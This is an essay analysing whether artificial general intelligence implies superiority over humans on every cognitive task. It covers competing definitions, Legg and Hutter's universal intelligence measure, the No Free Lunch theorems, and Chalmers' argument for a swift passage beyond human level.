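# Whether general intelligence implies outperforming humans on every cognitive task

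## What "general", "human-level" and "superhuman" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that could do well on a broad range of mental tasks, including tasks nobody had specifically prepared it for. Writers on AI risk often infer that once such a machine matched people overall, it would immediately or soon outperform them at every mental task. Whether this inference is sound depends on evidence about minds and machines, and also on what the words mean. "General", "human-level" and "superhuman" each have several meanings in the literature, and under some of those meanings the inference is true by definition.

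The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, so it is superhuman, meaning better than the best human at a stated task. It is also a narrow system, because its developers made it only to play chess. A typical adult loses to Stockfish every time but can do many things it cannot, such as add up a restaurant bill, follow the plot of a film, plan a journey and learn the rules of a new game, all moderately well. The adult has general intelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes as "common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across many natural and abstract domains. Some researchers dispute that even people are general in any strong sense, but people are clearly more general than Stockfish.

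Superintelligence combines generality with superhuman performance. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except writing limericks would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

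### Definitions in current use

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) try to replace the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. They rate a system's performance by comparing it with people on a given task, and its generality by the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. Above the lowest level, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

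| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (go) | None |
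| Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent AGI" may therefore be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a minority of others. Only the bottom right cell, for general systems that outperform all humans, describes superintelligence.

Papers disagree about ratings even in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo one level below the top, whereas *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), applying the same framework, calls it superhuman at go and not competent at anything else. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the more basic objection that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

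Surveys of AI researchers use another term, "high-level machine intelligence", whose meaning has shifted. Müller and Bostrom coined it for their 2012–13 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, where it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) but gave it a definition they called "more demanding", which required machines to be better and cheaper than humans at all tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the milestone is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, such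 as serving on a jury.

In that survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, forecasts also differed widely with the wording of the question. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Another group of respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suspect that framing affected the answers but do not know what explains the gap. A forecast for "human-level AI" is hard to interpret if changing "task" to "occupation" can move it by 69 years.

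Public campaigns have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it will be safe. Its preamble describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. A machine that beat everyone at 70% of cognitive tasks would fit the press release's description but not the preamble's. On launch day, 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* defined the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without mentioning tasks.

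### Which human, at what cost, with what tools

Much of the disagreement comes from which humans AI is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That is a lower bar than the skilled adults in the grid above, because most people in such a sample cannot program or read an X-ray.

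Others use top experts as the standard. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as those experts. No person has ever met that standard, which combines the abilities of different people, such as the best chess player and the best translator.

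*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an even higher bar. It requires an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and to do so perhaps ten times faster.

Whether a system counts as human-level can also depend on its cost and speed. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle. A person can solve one for about $5. o3 had reached human level in accuracy but was far too expensive to replace a paid worker. Such gaps may not last. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to thirteenfold a year, and at those rates a six-hundredfold difference would vanish in two and a half to four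 years.

Some definitions of AGI now include a cost limit. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expected year was 2050.

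Tools complicate comparisons between humans and machines. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a test of historical knowledge allows a machine to search the internet, it measures searching and not memory. They want human participants to have whatever tools the machine has. But people perform better with better tools, so the human standard rises as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by allowing their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010.

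The meaning of these terms also depends on which tasks count. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, arguing that robotics lags behind and that a machine need not have a body to count as general. Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a person who plays correctly will never lose, however intelligent the opponent. A machine therefore cannot literally be better than people at every task, and the sensible requirement is that it be better wherever there is room to be and never worse. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, handles this by counting a machine as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either much better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

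### Two senses of "human-level"

In the loose sense, a human-level machine is comparable to a person overall, though better at some tasks and worse at others. In the strict sense, it is at least as good as people at every mental task. The difference is large in practice because machines match people at different tasks at different times. Computers passed people at arithmetic long ago, for example. By the time a machine's weakest skill reaches human level, its stronger skills will probably be far beyond it. In *Human-Level AI* (2014), AI Impacts therefore expects that the first machine to be human-level in the strict sense would look "very super-human".

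In the strict sense, a human-level machine is by definition at least as good as humans at every task. The only uncertainty is whether anyone will build one, and how long after a machine that is human-level in the loose sense. A machine that is human-level in the loose sense may still be worse than humans at some tasks. An argument equivocates if it uses the loose sense to show that human-level AI is near and the strict sense to show what it will be able to do.

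AI Impacts prefers the strict sense, partly because the loose one is hard to pin down. A laboratory may pay more for a microscope than for a technician, for example, but that does not make the microscope human-level in any interesting way. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level machines may start to come true before any machine strictly qualifies. An ability profile, which lists a system's performance task by task compared with people, avoids having to choose between the two senses. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile with ten entries, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Each entry records the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

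### Three claims and what hangs on them

The inference from general intelligence to all-round superiority bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

On many tasks that matter, something could do much better than the best person. This is true of chess, which programs play far better than the world champion, but not of tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly.

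Another claim is that machines will pass quickly through the human range, which is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. This claim could be wrong even if abilities far above the human level are possible, because progress might be slow.

The last, about scope, is that machines pass people on every task, not just most of them. A machine could overtake the best humans at mathematics, programming and strategy within a few years of matching them, yet decades later still be worse than a good nurse at telling when a patient is hiding something.

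Arguments about catastrophic risk draw on these claims. If machines surpass human ability quickly, people may have little time to study roughly human-level systems before facing ones they cannot outwit. If machines surpass humans on every task, people will have no superior skill to use in their defence. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

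The case that AI is dangerous does not have to depend on it outperforming humans at every task, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) they allow that it may still lose to top humans at a few tasks, and they think an AI could cause extinction without being fully superintelligent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching three abilities (cyberattack, virology and automated AI research) instead of any threshold for AGI, because AI abilities are so uneven. Lacking an unrelated skill, such as folding clothes, would not make a machine with those abilities safer. Refuting the claim about every task would therefore weaken only some of the arguments for catastrophe.

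### Terms for the evidence

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a great many times. Nobody has to write the rules the network ends up following. Bostrom describes a network that learned from sonar recordings to distinguish submarines, mines and sea life more accurately than human experts.

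Reinforcement learning replaces the desired outputs with rewards. The system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning common in games, the system learns by playing against copies of itself, so it needs no human games to imitate.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other and with people. Its results mean little if the answers were in the system's training data, so Burnell and colleagues want the test items kept private.

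For games there is a better measure, the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the gap between two ratings carries meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. Since ratings come from results against other players, a high one shows how far a player stands above the opposition, and not how close that player is to perfect play.

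## Whether generality by itself implies superiority on every task

Doing well on a broad range of mental tasks does not by itself seem to imply that a machine does better than people on each of them, since people are general and still lose to Stockfish at chess. A defender of the inference can answer that people have too little general intelligence, and that a machine with enough of it would win at every task. Checking that answer requires a definition of general intelligence that allows for degrees.

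### What a high score guarantees

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They consider an agent, which is anything that observes, acts and collects rewards, and an environment, which is whatever responds to the agent's actions. Chess against a particular opponent is one environment and a maze is another. No environment pays out more than 1 in total. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

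Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

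A small invented case shows how the sum behaves. It has three environments, a generalist and a specialist.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.338 | 0.038 |

The generalist scores almost nine times as high and still loses badly in C. A higher total implies only that an agent does better than the other in at least one environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one of a family of measures that differ only in the weights they give to environments. The same limit applies to the entire family because every measure in it adds up scores across environments, whatever the weights.

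Legg and Hutter illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its reward in the chess environment is very high, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Conversely, an agent could come extremely close to the top of the scale and be hopeless at chess. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, playing it perfectly could add at most 2^(−1,000) to an agent's score.

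Even an agent with the maximum score does not win at every task. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player is answering yes, but in that round the questioner shoots players who do. A program with a fixed instruction to answer no in round thirteen survives, because its designer built in a fact that a general agent could not have learned in time.

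A partial reply is that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, provably approaches the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. In other words, a good enough learner catches up with the specialist if it can survive its mistakes and has plenty of time. But no computer can run AIXI, and real tasks allow limited time.

The measure also has no threshold above which an agent outperforms people. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. They note that much of the brain is devoted to processing sensory information, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below people. Rankings can change with the programming language used to measure K. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess would be short and its weight large, so Deep Blue would rank higher. Legg and Hutter expect such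 effects to be small for highly capable agents and simple languages, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove them.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

A famous result in the mathematics of search appears to go further and rule out all-round superiority altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that look for a good value of an unknown function by examining one point after another, never the same point twice. They proved that for any two such algorithms *a* and *b*,

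Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where the sums run over every possible function *f* from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, *m* is the number of points examined, and *d* is the list of values found. Any measure of success depends only on that list, so all algorithms have the same average success over all functions. A related theorem covers learning from examples. Averaged over every way of sorting things into two classes, any method of prediction is right on 50% of the cases it has not yet seen.

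An example with two closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are four possible arrangements. Two searchers each want to find a 1 in as few looks as possible, but they open different boxes first. Two guessers each open the left box and predict what is in the right one. One always predicts the same number as in the left box, and the other always predicts the other number.

| Left box | Right box | Looks needed, left first | Looks needed, right first | "The same" | "The opposite" |
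|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No 1 to find | No 1 to find | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Both searchers need four looks in total, and both guessers are right twice. A cleverer rule would not help, because after any observation the unopened box is as likely to hold a 0 as a 1.

Taken literally, the theorem means that no machine could beat people on every conceivable task, because a machine that found solutions faster than people on some functions would have to be slower on others. It also means that people cannot beat a random search on every conceivable task, which suggests that this is the wrong set of tasks to consider.

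The usual reply is that real tasks are not an even sample of all functions. Suppose the arrangement with 0 on the left and 1 on the right never occurs. In the three remaining cases, guessing "the same" is right twice and guessing "the opposite" is right once, and opening the left box first becomes the better search. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that when all functions in a set are equally likely, every search algorithm does equally well if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the points produces another function in the set. With two boxes, 7 of the 15 possible sets of arrangements meet this condition. With three boxes, 15 of 255 do, and for larger problems the share becomes negligible. Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely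 to meet it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence about the structure of real problems. Almost all strings of 0s and 1s are patternless. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a description at least 21 bits (less than three typed characters) shorter than themselves. Real data sets compress far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns well outside the fields they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures, and networks built for image recognition still learned to predict well from them, although the pictures had no spatial structure. One learner can therefore do well on many unrelated problems if the problems share a bias towards simplicity.

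Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against making this reply too quickly. The uneven distribution of real problems does not by itself show which algorithm suits them. If the missing arrangement had been two 0s, "the opposite" would have been the better guess. An algorithm succeeds to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on, and that fit needs an argument. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which researchers hold back some of their data and keep whichever method best predicts it. Over all possible functions, keeping the worst predictor would work equally well. No scientist would do that, but the preference for the best predictor rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

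The theorem does not rule out a machine that beats people at everything they care about. Those tasks are a small and highly structured selection, and the machine could make up for its success on them by doing worse on patternless problems that nobody wants solved. But the theorem also gives no reason to expect such a machine. Human minds have adapted to the structured world through evolution and learning, and a machine would have to fit that world better than they do on every one of these tasks.

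### Whether people are general at all

In December 2025, this theorem came up in a public dispute between two of the best-known figures in AI, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. He said, for example, that people play chess badly because they lack the memory and speed to search through many lines of play.

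Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. On his account, a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers both brains and the large models behind today's chatbots approximately general in this sense. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

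LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and bad at most others, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards but not by the standards of what is computationally easy. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could in theory compute anything given unlimited time and memory, real brains have finite memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

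Goldfeder and colleagues are right on that last point, which also applies to machines. A patient person with a pencil could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand. If the program examined ten million positions a second and the person needed a minute for each, the person would take 19 years to reproduce one second of its play. Two systems can both be general in Hassabis's sense and differ this much in what they achieve in the same time. His definition therefore supports neither the claim that a general machine would outperform people nor the claim that it would not.

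The conclusions that Goldfeder and colleagues draw for machines are less secure. They argue that a system which divides finite resources among many tasks will do worse on each than a system that concentrates on one, and that the AI which folds proteins should therefore not be the AI that folds laundry. But this compares a general machine with a specialised machine. The inference at issue compares a general machine with people. A general machine could lose to Stockfish and still beat Carlsen. And resources need not be equal: if a machine had a thousand times the computing power that an expert's brain brings to a job, and spread it evenly over a hundred jobs, each would still get ten times as much as the expert could give it. (Whether extra computing power turns into extra skill is another matter.)

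Learning one task can also help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this for tasks with a common structure, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other during training. They also allow that a generalist might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. Instead of general intelligence, they propose aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do. So the best-known critics of the word "general" do not think that human ability is a limit, and if Carlsen is objectively bad at chess, much better play than his is possible.

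Around the same time, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, they did not require superintelligence or anything that no individual person achieves, such as never making mistakes and mastering every subject. They sorted the evidence into three levels: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. In their view, the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two.

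If Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence already exists without superiority on every task, so the first does not immediately bring the second. It could still do so soon afterwards. Someone could also use a stricter definition to argue that general intelligence has not arrived yet, but this defends the inference by moving towards a definition that includes superiority on every task.

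### Ladders and uneven profiles

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *WIRED*, argued that intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can place parrots, dolphins and octopuses in a single order of intelligence. Kelly therefore rejected the picture of minds on a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people some way up and machines climbing. That picture may explain much of the appeal of inferring superiority from generality, because it implies that a higher mind is better in every respect. Kelly predicted that machines would exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He observed that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at everything the person's body can do.

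In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not one number. They add that this is also true of animals, yet people are far ahead of chimpanzees. Complications and limits need not take effect exactly at the human level. A machine could have weaknesses of its own and still be far ahead of people.

The two positions are compatible, as Kelly's squirrel example shows. People decide whether to clear or protect the squirrel's forest, but the squirrel still has a better memory for acorns. One mind can therefore be far more capable than another overall and still be worse at some tasks. Kelly also argues that engineers can never optimise everything at once. This argument has the same weakness as the one about proteins and laundry, because it limits what a machine can do with a given amount of resources, not how a larger machine compares with a person.

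Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the philosophical version of Kelly's argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no principled way to list and weight all the goals and environments. One formula could give a machine a score of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give a very different score. Legg and Hutter's problem with the choice of language is an example. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities beyond any person's with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

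Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems with this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "savants". Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that is indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. A chatbot would have to become worse at many things to meet that definition, and Schneider denies that AI must pass through that stage on the way to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that even if intelligence lay on a single scale, a machine could reach the human level with a different pattern of strengths, much as hikers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. Superhuman machines may therefore arrive without a humanlike one appearing first as a warning.

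Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their minds work differently from machines. That difference alone does not guarantee any human advantage, because a machine's abilities can be very uneven and still exceed human abilities on every task. Their best evidence is that researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, will confidently give it the wrong label. Optical illusions reveal comparable weaknesses in people. If "every task" includes tasks that an opponent designs after studying the machine, then the machine is superior on every task only if a deliberate search for exceptions would find none.

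Outperforming people on every task is also demanding for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a machine has a 95% chance of outperforming people on any given task, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of outperforming them on all of 100 tasks is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 99% chance on each task, it rises to 37%. Real tasks are not independent, since a faster or better-trained machine would improve on many at once, so the chance of outperforming people on all of them is higher than these figures suggest. How much higher depends on how widely one underlying improvement helps across tasks. That is an empirical question, and measurements of current systems' performance on different tasks bear on it more directly than any definition.

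### Superhuman on arrival

One argument for inferring superiority from generality is that, as AI Impacts points out, a machine that is human-level in the strict sense of matching people at every task will have passed them at most tasks before it catches up on the last. The reasoning is sound, but how much it establishes depends on how much time separates those two points.

Suppose the dates on which machines pass people at 100 tasks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years. The latest of 100 independent draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so machines would pass people at the last task about 7.5 years after the average date. By then, they would have been ahead for at least five years on about 80 tasks, including about 20 on which they had been ahead for more than ten. If they kept improving after they drew level, they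 would be far ahead on most of the tasks.

Dividing mental work into more tasks delays strict human level, but the delay grows slowly. With 10 tasks, the last comes about 4.6 years after the average, and with 1,000, about 9.7 years after.

The spread of the dates matters much more. With a standard deviation of half a year, the last task falls only about 1.25 years after the average one. Strictly human-level AI then arrives soon after AI that is human-level in the loose sense, but it has had little time to pull ahead and is far superior only if progress is very fast. It is therefore hard to use the argument to support both the claim that strictly human-level AI will come soon and the claim that it will be vastly superhuman at most things when it arrives, because a wider spread of dates increases its lead but also lengthens the wait.

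If one of the 100 tasks were replaced with tic-tac-toe, where the machine can only equal people, the date of strict human level would hardly change, but no machine could ever be better than people at all 100 tasks. Even without such a task, a machine that first reaches strict human level has only just matched people on its last task, so "superhuman on arrival" can mean superhuman at most tasks, but not at all of them. On other tasks with low ceilings, the machine's lead would stay small however long ago it passed people.

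The dates also don't have to follow a bell curve. If a machine reached human level on 99 tasks within a decade and on the last one thirty years after that, it would not reach strict human level until the last task. By then it would be further ahead on the other 99 than in any of the cases above, and for most of those thirty years it would have been enormously capable without meeting the strict definition.

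In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicts that AI will remain "incomparable to humans", better at some things and worse at others, for an extended period after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. That period could well last longer than it took to reach AGI. By AGI he means roughly a system that outperforms the median worker on most tasks in most jobs that people can do remotely.

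Barak gives two reasons why machines would not surpass people in general work as quickly as they did in chess. The first is that, as far as anyone could tell when he wrote, ability grew with the logarithm of computing power, so a model twice or even ten times as large was only modestly better. He likened the difference between GPT-4 and its predecessor, which had taken about a hundredth of the computing power to train, to that between a college student and a high-school student. The second is that a job draws on many skills. A model that does half of a job as well as a person exceeds people in some of those skills and falls short in others, and making it larger improves them at different rates. Even if each skill appears suddenly, the average over all of them rises gradually.

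The logarithm leads to slow progress only if computing power grows slowly. Barak assumed a tenfold improvement every 5 to 10 years, counting better algorithms as well as better chips. At that rate, another hundredfold step like the one to GPT-4 would take 10 to 20 years. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to thirteenfold a year, which implies a hundredfold step in roughly two to three years. Barak's examples are also dated, including GPT-4's inability to notice that it had lost at tic-tac-toe. But his argument about mixtures of skills does not depend on his growth rate or his examples, so it still gives a reason to expect the dates to be spread out, though perhaps over fewer years than he had in mind.

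### Two routes to doing many things

How widely the dates are spread depends partly on how developers get machines to do new tasks. In the task-based approach, they prepare a system for each task separately, with its own data and training. In the generalisation-based approach, they train a system on tasks with plentiful data and rely on it to apply what it has learned to tasks it has never practised. These approaches differ in degree. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games through self-play and then beat opponents with other styles of play, which could count as either a single task or a small step of generalisation.

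The task-based route works well where practice is plentiful. A program can play millions of games of chess, and a fleet of cars can record millions of hours of driving. It works badly for a job such as running a company. Reinforcement learning can take billions of steps even on simple problems, but there are few chief executives to learn from, and their decisions may take years to show results, which also depend on circumstances that will never recur. People learn such jobs by generalising. Almost nothing in human evolution or childhood resembles managing a firm, but both develop abilities that managers can use, such as abstraction and communication. A machine would probably have to generalise too.

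If developers used only the task-based approach, training systems for specific tasks, machines would surpass people one task at a time, and people could remain better for a very long time at tasks that lack good data. The generalisation-based approach produces systems that can do many tasks, but not necessarily at the highest level. A general system might be reasonably good at chess, medicine and law and still lose to a program built for chess.

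A natural reply is that a general system can use specialised programs as well as its own general abilities. It can run Stockfish, or write a chess program itself, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a fairly easy way to surpass Carlsen. If it always recognises which program suits a problem and can run that program in time, its performance on each task is the better of its own unaided performance and that of the best program available. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for a generalist with specialised parts; here the parts can also be outside the system, and the system can make new ones. A language model's weakness at chess when unaided would then be little evidence of how well it plays when it can use other software.

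People can use Stockfish too. If both sides have the same tools, a general system loses its advantage at chess and keeps only whatever advantage it has in choosing, building and combining tools. Writing a narrow program also requires some way to tell whether it works. Testing a chess program takes a few thousand games, but a program for choosing a company's direction over the next ten years would take a decade to produce its first result. For that task, a general system would have to rely on judgement it had acquired elsewhere, as human executives do.

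## Arguments that machines would soon pass human level

Even if general intelligence does not include superiority over people by definition, it might lead to it soon afterwards. The most careful argument for this comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

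1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. He allows centuries for the first premise. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

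Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and that observers would exist only on planets where that luck occurred. In a second paper, *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to his critics and treated the argument from evolution as secondary. Chen and colleagues would need neither argument, because they hold that current language models already have general intelligence.

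The second premise matters most for inferring that a machine with general intelligence would outperform humans. It is about the step from the level of an average person to beyond that of the best one, so it is a version of the claim that machines pass quickly through the human range.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that AI will come from an extendible method, that people will soon be able to extend that method, and that extending it will produce AI+. Given his definition, only the first premise is open to dispute.

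Some methods are not. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds every day, but couples do not have cleverer children by getting better at sex. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain, has a similar limit. Early improvements might turn a crude simulation into a working mind, but after that a better emulation only resembles the original more closely, and a perfect emulation of an average person has the abilities of an average person. The same goes for a machine that people build purely to imitate them, if the only measure of success is how closely it matches what they do. (How far training on human examples limits a machine in practice is a question for experiments.)

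Most other methods of building AI look extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program. If AI comes from machine learning, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. If it comes from artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the most successful ones produce the next generation, researchers can refine the selection or run the process for longer.

The first two premises are in some tension, because Chalmers relies mainly on emulation to show that human-level AI is possible, but emulation is the method least likely to lead beyond human level. He accepts that emulation alone would not produce AI+, but expects it to help people find a method that would, because researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works.

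The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise requires only a small, finite extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. The amount needed depends on the gap between the average human and the best. People across that range have brains of similar size and design, which suggests that the gap is modest in engineering terms. But a method that could be extended only slightly might stop partway through the range.

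Progress could also stall at human level for some deeper reason. Chalmers considers the possibilities that human minds are as intelligent as minds can be, that there is no easy way to get from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, and that people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds none of them very plausible, since it would be a coincidence if the limit were exactly at human level.

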